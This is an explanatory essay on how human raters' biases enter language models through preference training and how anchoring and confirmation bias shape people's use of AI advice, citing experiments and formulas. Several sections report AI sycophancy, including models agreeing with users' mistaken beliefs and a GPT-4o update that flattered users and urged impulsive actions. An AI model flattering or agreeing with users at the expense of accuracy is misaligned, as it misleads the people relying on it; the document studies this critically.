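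This error can be tested separately from the fault in the sample. A researcher could show two groups of people the same ratings and tell only one group who had clicked and who had not. If both groups gave the same estimate of what users want, the informed group would have ignored the selection. People who allow for the selection, as METR did when it called its own results unreliable, still have a biased sample but have not made the cognitive error. Even the person doing the choosing can need some effort to notice the selection. One of METR's developers, who had been avoiding tasks that took two hours with AI and twenty without, reported, "I found I am actually heavily biased sampling the issues."

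## How human raters' biases enter a model during training

Preference data can be biased even when the raters represent the whole population, because people of every background may prefer answers that agree with them or use familiar wording. Training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a consistent pattern in the model's answers.

### From a choice to a habit

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a rater who reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Suppose an analyst writes, "I think job training gets ten more people in every hundred into work," when the best evaluations put the figure at four. Answer A agrees with the analyst, and answer B corrects the figure.

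Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. They fit the scores so that they predict the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If raters pick the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, its score ends up 0.20 higher than the other answer's, since sigmoid(0.20) is about 0.55. The gap would be the same whether every rater leaned slightly towards the agreeing answer, or one rater in ten always chose it and the rest split evenly.

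Finally, developers adjust the LLM so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of this step:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × r) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. The table applies the formula to an LLM that, before training, agreed with the analyst half the time and corrected the figure the other half. Each entry is the share of answers that agree with the analyst after training.

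| Strength of training (β) | Raters choose agreement 45% of the time | Raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Raters choose agreement 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 27% | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 12% | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 2% | 98% | Over 99% |

At a strength of 1, the LLM agrees exactly as often as raters prefer agreement. At a strength of 10, it agrees in 88 percent of answers when raters prefer agreement 55 percent of the time. The column for raters who lean towards the correction shows that training amplifies a good tendency in the same way.

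The formula holds for any trait of an answer, including length and confidence. Suppose raters also choose the longer of two answers 55 percent of the time, and the more confident one equally often, and the three preferences are independent. An answer that is agreeable, long and confident would then score 0.60 higher than one that is none of these, and raters would choose it 65 percent of the time. If the LLM originally gave the two answers equally often, training at a strength of 5 would make it give the first 95 percent of the time.

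The original model also affects how much the habit grows. If the model had agreed with the analyst only 1 percent of the time, training at a strength of 10 would have raised that to 7 percent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly vanishes when a model's confidence in the facts is already high. They also warn that real training only approximates the formula, because comparisons and computing power are limited.

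### How far ratings explain sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), examined human raters' choices between answers, using data published by the AI company Anthropic. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was among the best predictors of their choices. They were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

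Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models have also learned to favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had an LLM write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

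Average scores do not reliably predict what training will do. Suppose an LLM has ten possible answers that agree with the analyst. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction 60 percent of the time, but 99 percent reject the tenth because it insults the council. That one answer pulls the average score for agreement below the correction's score. Yet unless training is very weak, it would eliminate the tenth answer and make the other nine more common.

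Shapira and colleagues also tested what happens when a program generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on questions where agreeing answers scored higher on average and decreased on the others. This supports the mechanism, but the researchers had instructed an LLM to write the agreeing and correcting answers for the scoring test, and these may differ from the answers it would give without that instruction.

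A more recent study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), narrows the claim. It graded answers in three collections of human choices, taking into account whether what the user said was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The ratings may still contribute to sycophancy, since strong training can enlarge a small average difference. But raters who prefer agreement with a user who is right are not teaching sycophancy, so simply counting how often raters prefer the more agreeable answer overstates the problem.

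Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistake. The answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who knows better, or the rater may share the mistake. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, ratings should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. This would apply to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products, where users rate answers to their own prompts.

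On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help shape its models, and that in this update it "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The episode fits the idea that raters' biases enter a model through their feedback, but the update also adjusted the model's default personality, so it is hard to tell how much the ratings contributed.

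### A taste for familiar wording

Raters may also reward an answer for sounding familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this "typicality bias" and link it to findings in psychology that people like what they have encountered before and tend to believe text that is easy to read.

They tested the idea on a public data set in which people had rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. To measure how typical each answer was, the researchers used the probability that a base model, one with pretraining only, assigned to its text. They then fitted this equation:

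reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise

If raters did not care about typicality, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

In the training formula, this reward raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + αβ. Suppose the base model opens a report on job training in one of three equally good ways, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. A power of 4 changes these to 87, 11 and 2 percent. The answer that was already most common becomes more dominant over equally good ones, a loss of variety that researchers call mode collapse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an LLM asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same joke each time. When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. Across poems, stories and jokes, asking for several answers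 with their probabilities increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, which suggests that much of the variety survives training.

The estimate of α may partly reflect good judgment by raters. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and conventional writing is often easier to follow, so a rater who finds it more helpful may be right. Loss of variety is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some data, produce more varied text than the human writing they should match. But the same paper notes that where raters do favour typical answers, collecting more preference data does not remove the effect.

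### People who check a machine's labels

Developers also train models on labelled data, such as documents with the key figures marked. To save money, they often have an AI system suggest the labels and pay people to check them. Any error the checkers accept enters the training data.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this arrangement with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Next to each table was a figure, "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. In fact the researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and experts had already established the right ones. The researchers randomly varied three conditions:

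- whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one;
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75.

Only the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones, counted towards the results. Participants who had to enter a correction missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics and the time they took. Neither the first three figures nor the bonus had a clear effect.

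Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about these attitudes a week earlier, those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures. This is a correlation, so changing someone's opinion of AI might not change how well they check.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused, and automation bias cannot be estimated without that number. Some errors were simply hard to spot. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31 percent of those that broke a reporting rule. If a batch contained 100 errors of each kind, checking at these rates would leave 18 typing mistakes and 69 broken rules. The labels would be more accurate overall, but about four-fifths of the remaining errors would be broken rules. That mixture is worse for training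 because a model can learn an error that is always made in the same way more easily than it can learn scattered typing mistakes.

### Where anchoring and framing errors come from

LLMs also make errors that resemble human anchoring and framing. Framing means judging the same facts differently depending on their wording, for instance preferring a treatment with "90 percent survival" to one with "10 percent mortality". Human ratings may not be the main source of these errors.

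Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of later training on example answers. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of examples. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings, which gave 12 models. They measured 32 biases by comparing the models' answers to pairs of prompts. In the anchoring test, one prompt asked how large an allocation to make, and the other first asked whether it should be more than 74 percent. The more the answer to the second prompt exceeded the answer to the first, the stronger the anchoring.

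Models with the same pretraining had more similar sets of biases than models with the same fine-tuning examples. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly a grouping separates the models, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10, grouping by examples 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. Even 0.10 is a low score, which means the groups overlapped a great deal. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

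The later training still had a large effect. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After training on their original examples, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the examples, most of the resulting models kept the direction of bias typical of their pretrained model, so the examples apparently brought out a tendency the pretrained model already had.

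These biases may come from the pretraining text, which contains many judgments by people who were themselves anchored or swayed by wording. But Itzhak and colleagues did not trace any bias to particular texts, and their two main models differ in design as well as in pretraining text. They studied small models and did not test training on preference data, so raters may still add to these biases.

### How often the models err

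In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios designed to provoke eight biases. They turned the scenarios into multiple-choice problems and gave them to 45 models, which produced more than 2.8 million answers. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

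The rates behind these averages vary widely by bias. The o4-mini model gave the biased answer in 27.9 percent of anchoring problems, 5.9 percent of framing problems and 2.8 percent of confirmation problems. Larger models generally did better, but most of the improvement came as models grew to 32 billion weights.

The percentages also depend on what the researchers counted as bias. In one of their examples, the choice is between a guaranteed 100 coins and a gamble worth 150 on average. They count taking the guaranteed coins as biased, although a cautious person could reasonably do so. A model that guessed at random between two or three options would also often pick the biased one, so the 57.3 percent may partly reflect weak comprehension. Itzhak and colleagues' paired prompts avoid this problem, because random guesses would on average be the same with and without the anchor.

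In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (2024), Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues added one misleading sentence to each of 1,273 medical exam questions, for example that most colleagues believed a certain wrong answer. Accuracy fell in all six models tested, including GPT-4. Some of the sentences, such as one reporting that doctors most often make a certain diagnosis, would count as evidence in a real clinic, so a model that gives them some weight is not necessarily biased.

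In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British exam for doctors, asking each question three times in each of two modes. The fast mode got 94.8 percent right and the slower one 97.2 percent. That left 30 and 16 wrong answers, too few for firm conclusions about which biases are most common. High accuracy on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of how the model would respond to a misleading sentence.

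Recent models still make errors in tests designed to provoke them. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers models including Gemini 3.1, Claude 4.6 and Qwen 3.6. In a task that set a positively worded option against a "10% failure rate", every model except Qwen 3.6 in English overwhelmingly chose the positive wording. Most models also favoured the option labelled C when the label carried no meaning. Always choosing the same option is harmless if the options are truly equal, but the same preference may also affect choices where the better option has the less attractive wording.

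### Is "cognitive" the right word?

The usual definition of cognitive bias covers only human judgment, so strictly speaking an LLM cannot have one. Diyasena and colleagues more carefully write of "cognitive bias-like" errors. But there is a good argument for using the term more loosely, because psychologists identify anchoring in people by their behavior, not by its cause. By the same test, an LLM shows anchoring if its estimates follow an irrelevant number as people's do.

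Naming an LLM's error after a human bias such as anchoring can mislead, because the name also suggests a cause and a remedy. A person who anchors may be tired or short of time, and a break or a second look might help. Neither tiredness nor impatience explains an LLM's error, so it may need a different remedy.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave LLMs code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an automatic analysis tool. They ran 16,572 audits on 11 model configurations, using 916 pairs of functions, each consisting of a flawed function and its repaired version. Some notes were true. Others gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, or a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

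False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances, and often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. If the notes had only made the models more or less willing to report flaws, false assurances and false alarms should have changed the verdicts by similar amounts.

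This looks very much like automation bias. Inability to read the code does not seem to explain it, since one of the models made 337 statements about the structure of a different set of programs in a preliminary test and got none wrong. In several early audits, the same model dropped its own correct judgment in favour of a note. When Liu and Gao had a model check each note in a separate step and then showed it which notes had failed, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

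The results for instructions are a reason not to take the comparison with humans too far. The most successful instruction, which told the model to treat assurances as claims to verify, worked in the first set of tests but failed on new code. "Automation bias" fairly describes what these models did, as long as it does not imply that they did it for the same reasons as people.

### From people to the model and back

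Bias can also pass from models back to people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, describe a feedback loop in which a model learns a small human bias and amplifies it, and its users then absorb the larger bias. According to Beck and colleagues' summary of the work, interacting with a biased AI system can amplify people's own biases more than interacting with other people does.

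A calculation shows how bias could grow as people and models influence each other. Suppose raters choose the more favourable of two equally fair summaries of a job-training study 55 percent of the time. Developers train an LLM on these choices at a strength of 5, starting from a model that writes both kinds equally often. People who use the LLM then move 30 percent of the way from their own rate towards the model's, and developers use their choices to train the next model.

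| Round | Raters choose the favourable summary | The LLM writes the favourable summary | The raters' rate after using the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 89% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 98% | 78% |

The growth depends on both steps in the cycle. If training only reproduced the raters' 55 percent, using the LLM would leave them at 55 percent. If the raters never saw the LLM's summaries, each new model would stay at 73 percent. In practice, developers may also recruit new raters and add new human writing, which would slow the growth.

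The same could happen with familiar wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites earlier findings that stories written with AI help are more alike, and that repeatedly training models on other models' output removes the rarest cases. A rater who has read many such stories may find their style even more familiar and reward it again.

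## Anchoring on what the AI says first

An analyst who asks an LLM for an estimate before making their own starts from the LLM's figure. People often estimate by adjusting an initial value, and they usually adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. In their classic paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) called this effect anchoring.

Their best-known demonstration used a wheel of fortune. Participants watched it stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw the number 10, and 45 in the group that saw 65. The 55-point gap between the starting numbers thus produced a 20-point gap between the estimates, 36 percent as large. Paying participants for accuracy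 did not reduce the effect.

People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result by too little.

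The wheel's number was irrelevant, but an LLM's estimate usually carries some information. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) compares using such an estimate to pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. That is a sensible start, and the buyer goes wrong only by adjusting too little for the extra bedroom. Researchers therefore need to know how far people move towards an AI's figure and how far they should, not only whether they move.

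### The weight of advice

The usual way to measure this is the judge-adviser system, an experimental design that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. One participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. In many of these experiments the "adviser" is only a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier participants, as Treffenstädt (2017) notes in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, so the design needs little change to test advice from an AI. The result is a fraction:

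weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the analyst in the imaginary city guesses that 40 percent of participants will find work, the AI's estimate is 60 percent, and the analyst then settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and 1 means the analyst adopted it.

The fraction is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. Researchers lose those cases, although an AI that agrees with the analyst may well discourage further checking. The weight can also fall below 0 or above 1. If the analyst reacts against the AI and drops to 30, the weight is −0.5. If the AI says 41 and the analyst ends at 43, the weight is 3, even though the estimate has barely changed.

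Some researchers cut such values off at 0 and 1. Others divide the distance the judge moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the judge moved toward the advice or away from it. The analyst who dropped from 40 to 30 would score 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25, like someone who had followed the advice a little.

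A mean weight of 0.5 can come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half the people adopt it and half ignore it. People often either keep their own figure or adopt the advised one, which looks more like deciding whom to believe than adjusting from an anchor.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way towards an adviser's estimate when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37 percent when it was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested expertise. Bailey and colleagues consider moving halfway rational when advice is independent and well meant, so by that standard people usually take too little. Some psychologists also attributed this to anchoring, with people anchored on their own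 first estimate. According to Treffenstädt, later comparisons supported other explanations more, such as people knowing their own reasons better than the adviser's.

### Pathologists and an AI's estimate

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied these methods to 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. More than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests require a minimum share of tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample with too few, the test may wrongly come back negative.

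The participants first judged the images without AI. Two weeks later they judged them again, this time seeing an AI program's estimate and its markings of the cells it had detected. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The program was an image detector, not an LLM. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
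|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgments overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the overturned judgments (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The weights come from an equation that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Over all 560 assisted estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44, so the two counted almost equally. The AI's share was larger under the countdown.

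Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 cases, or 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. In 29 cases, the AI led an expert to switch from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure, the switches did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell. The 7 percent is a share of all cases, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases in which the expert had been right alone and the AI was wrong.

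Time pressure did not make these reversals more common. Their average error was 8 points larger under the countdown, but each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. On the version of the weight that runs from 0 to 1, each step up a four-level scale of experience was associated with a drop of 0.06. This implies a difference of 0.18 between people with more than 15 years in the field and people with fewer than five, though only two participants were in the second group. Participants who had felt surer of their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less (0.03 per point on a five-point scale, a borderline result). Greater confidence during the assisted round, however, was associated with more reliance, by 0.08 per point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that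 feeling reassured makes people rely on the AI, but relying on it may equally reassure them.

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody repeated the task without the AI. Experts who re-estimated an image while ignoring the AI would still tend to come close to its estimate when that estimate was accurate, because both were estimating the same cells. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points. Suppose also that the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate each contain an independent error with a standard deviation of 18 points, which would give average errors close to those the experts made alone. The equation would then give the AI a weight of about 0.40 even if it had not influenced any of the experts.

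Real experts tend to repeat their own mistakes, which would make this spurious weight smaller, but it probably still accounts for some of the 0.44. Some of the 38 reversals would also have happened without any AI, since an estimate close to 25 percent can cross that threshold on a second look. A comparison group would have shown how many.

### Drafts, labels and shortlists

Generative AI can also supply a starting point that isn't a number. If an LLM drafts a report, the analyst starts with its choice of opening, order and tone. An analyst who reads an LLM's summary of an evaluation sees the findings presented as important before seeing the others. Given a shortlist of "renew, expand, or renew with changes", the analyst may compare those three options without considering closure. An analyst given a suggested plan may improve each step without asking whether the steps are the right ones.

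None of this fits the weight-of-advice formula, because a draft can't be placed on a line between two numbers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) adds that an LLM's text may be partly correct or concern a matter of opinion, whereas earlier research mostly dealt with tasks that had clear standards. Researchers have had to use other measures, such as how closely the final text resembles the draft.

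In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to produce texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. They wrote some texts alone. For others, they listed the details they wanted, received an LLM's draft of about 150 words, and edited it to sound like themselves. The researchers then compared the texts using a program that recognises authors by their style.

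Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited texts remained closer to the LLM's style than to the same person's unaided writing. They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than that unaided writing. Participants still felt that the edited texts represented them about as well as the texts they had written alone. Since they were trying to sound like themselves, they seem to have changed the drafts too little by their own standard, though they may have stopped partly because they were content with a decent draft. The unaided texts could also be as short as 150 characters, so differences in length may have affected the comparison.

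The number of edits someone makes to an AI draft is poor evidence of anchoring on its own, because a good draft may need few. In a randomised trial reported in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Majumder and Lee, 2025), researchers edited abstracts for an imaginary conference. When they did not know who had written an abstract, they changed the AI-generated ones less than the human ones, often because they found them more readable. The AI-generated abstracts could reach a similar level of acceptability with little revision.

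Better evidence comes from comparing people who see a suggestion with people who do not. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) made this comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 people who labelled passages by theme. The main set was 200 passages from conversations in New York about vaccines and community resources. One group saw only the passages. Other groups also saw labels from GPT-4, shown as a list of suggestions, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted options on the screen. Five people labelled each passage, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

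The suggestions shifted the labels significantly towards the LLM's. They did not save time, but people who received them felt more confident. Many passages had several defensible labels, so a shift is not necessarily a mistake. The shift is a problem if the labels are supposed to record what people think independently, or to grade the LLM. Suppose people working alone agree with the LLM on 70 passages in 100, and people who see its suggestions agree on 85. Graded against the second group's labels, the LLM appears 15 points better, though it has not changed. Schroeder and colleagues found this kind of rise in the LLM's measured performance. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Choi and colleagues in which analysts drew up different lists of topics depending on whether they had seen an LLM's list.

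LLMs are also prone to anchoring, so the starting point they give a user may itself be arbitrary. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the order of otherwise identical search results affected the answers of nine models.

However, advice does not always change people's decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared participants who discussed a donation with an LLM, discussed it with another person, or received no advice. The three groups' final donations did not differ. People probably have firmer views about how much to donate than about the percentage of tumour cells in an image, so advice would influence them less.

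### How much weight is too much?

Giving half the weight to a good adviser can be entirely rational. If two estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel when someone combines them. The most accurate combination depends on how large the errors typically are:

best weight of advice = (own error)² ÷ ((own error)² + (adviser's error)²)

If the AI is as accurate as the analyst, its estimate should get a weight of 0.5. The best weight is 0.8 if its typical error is half the analyst's, and 0.2 if its error is twice as large. The rule assumes that the two errors are independent, an assumption that is easily violated. If the analyst's guess and the AI's figure come from the same flawed evaluation, averaging them cancels none of the error. The same is true if the analyst mentioned the guess in the prompt and the AI repeated it.

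*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses this way of combining estimates to model how people treat advice. It also reports an online game in which 69 participants forecast figures for a city. When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. A third would be the ideal weight if all three forecasts were equally accurate and independent.

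People who average in this way are also predictable. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a rule that shifted one adviser's figure to offset the other's error. If the right answer was 50 and one adviser's figure was 60, the rule would change the other's to 40. Participants' final forecasts became more accurate on average, although the adjusted advice could be wrong by design.

Collins uses the case for rational weighting to criticise an earlier experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022). The researchers asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, and told them that an AI model was 85 percent accurate. The practice examples matched that figure. In the main test, the researchers reversed some of the predictions, which lowered the accuracy to 58 percent, and treated agreement with the reversed predictions as a sign of anchoring bias. Collins argues that people with good reason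 to think an adviser is right 85 percent of the time should usually follow it, including when it turns out to be wrong. In a second experiment, the conditions that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones. Collins concludes that people more often give AI advice too little weight than too much.

This is a sound objection to any study that counts only the wrong advice people accept, but it does not apply to advice that people know to be irrelevant and should ignore. When psychologists told participants that a piece of advice was useless, participants still moved towards it, and the effect remained after the researchers allowed for any deliberate use of the advice. At least part of the influence of advice is therefore anchoring in the original sense. Researchers could run a comparable test with an LLM by leaving a placeholder figure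 in a draft, telling analysts that it means nothing, and checking whether their estimates move towards it.

Rosbach and colleagues' experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Giving good and bad advice the same weight, despite having the means to tell them apart, would also have suggested bias. Rosbach and colleagues take the 0.30 as a sign that the experts could not fully disregard poor advice. But the experts could not know for certain which advice was poor, so the ideal weight was probably above zero, and looking at the images again would have produced some of the difference between the two weights even without AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment on how well people can supervise LLMs, similarly found that participants moved towards the LLM's guess, but less when it was wrong.

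If nothing on the screen distinguishes a good figure from a bad one, even a careful person will weigh them equally, so a fair test has to include information that helps people tell them apart. Researchers could show every analyst the same LLM estimate, attaching a sound evaluation of the city's programme for half of them and an evaluation of an unrelated programme for the rest. If both groups read the attachment and still moved their own estimates equally far toward the LLM's, the figure would be influencing them regardless of the evidence behind it.

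## Confirmation bias in prompts, answers and the reading of answers

Unlike anchoring, which can influence someone with no prior opinion, confirmation bias begins with a belief the user already holds. It can protect that belief at three points in a conversation with an LLM. An analyst who wants the city to renew its job-training programme may ask a one-sided question, such as "Why does job training work?" The LLM may accept the question's premise, partly because raters rewarded agreement during training. If the answer is mixed, the analyst may still read it as support.

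### Wason's rule-discovery task

The psychologist Peter Wason published the classic test of confirmation bias in 1960. Participants learned that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and tried to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, the experimenter told them whether it fitted. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that participants overwhelmingly proposed sets that fitted their current guess. Someone who suspected "even numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12 and hear that it fitted. But the rule was "increasing numbers", so every set that fitted this guess also fitted the rule. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because that set fits the rule but not the guess.

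Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that testing the cases where one expects a "yes" is close to the best strategy when the thing sought is rare. A technician who suspects that one unusual command crashes a program learns more by running that command than by running a hundred others. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the truth. Suppose job training helps people of all ages, but an analyst believes that it helps only the young. Every study of young participants will fit that belief, and only a study of older ones could correct it.

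### One-sided questions

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, looked for the same habit in people's searches. They asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 percent of the search terms leaned to one side. People's beliefs weakly predicted which way the terms leaned, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, among 713 other people who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent of that group said they had chosen their search term to confirm what they believed, so most one-sided searching was probably unintentional.

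To test whether wording matters, Leung and Urminsky also assigned questions at random. In one experiment, 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Although the answers, from the older GPT-3.5 model, acknowledged the other side, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime. In a similar experiment with Google, 346 Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52 percent chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for risks.

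Random assignment shows the effect a slanted question can have, but most people's own questions are less slanted. Another experiment, again with Google and caffeine, recorded people's beliefs before searching, their search terms and their beliefs afterwards. Among people who wrote their own search terms, a one-point difference in prior belief was associated with a 0.64-point difference afterwards. Only 0.045 points of that, or about 7 percent, was mediated by the direction of the search term. Most of the persistence therefore had some other cause, and people who already knew something about caffeine had good reason to keep their view.

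A prompt to an LLM can reveal more of the user's belief than a few search words. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, gives the example of a user who asks how a hidden organisation secretly orchestrated some event. A model that continues from that premise will explain how the organisation did it, and its later replies will build on that explanation. Du offers this as a hypothesis and presents no data.

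### Answers that agree

Stating a belief in a prompt can be enough to make a model agree with it. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who added statements such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions. Models from seven families agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7 percent of the time on average.

Batista and Griffiths argue that such agreement can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. Take someone who thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers increasing by two" and "any three even numbers". With numbers up to 20, the narrow rule allows 8 sets and the broad one allows 1,000. The user now sees 8-10-12 and applies Bayes' rule:

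new odds = old odds × (probability of the example under the narrow rule ÷ its probability under the broad rule)

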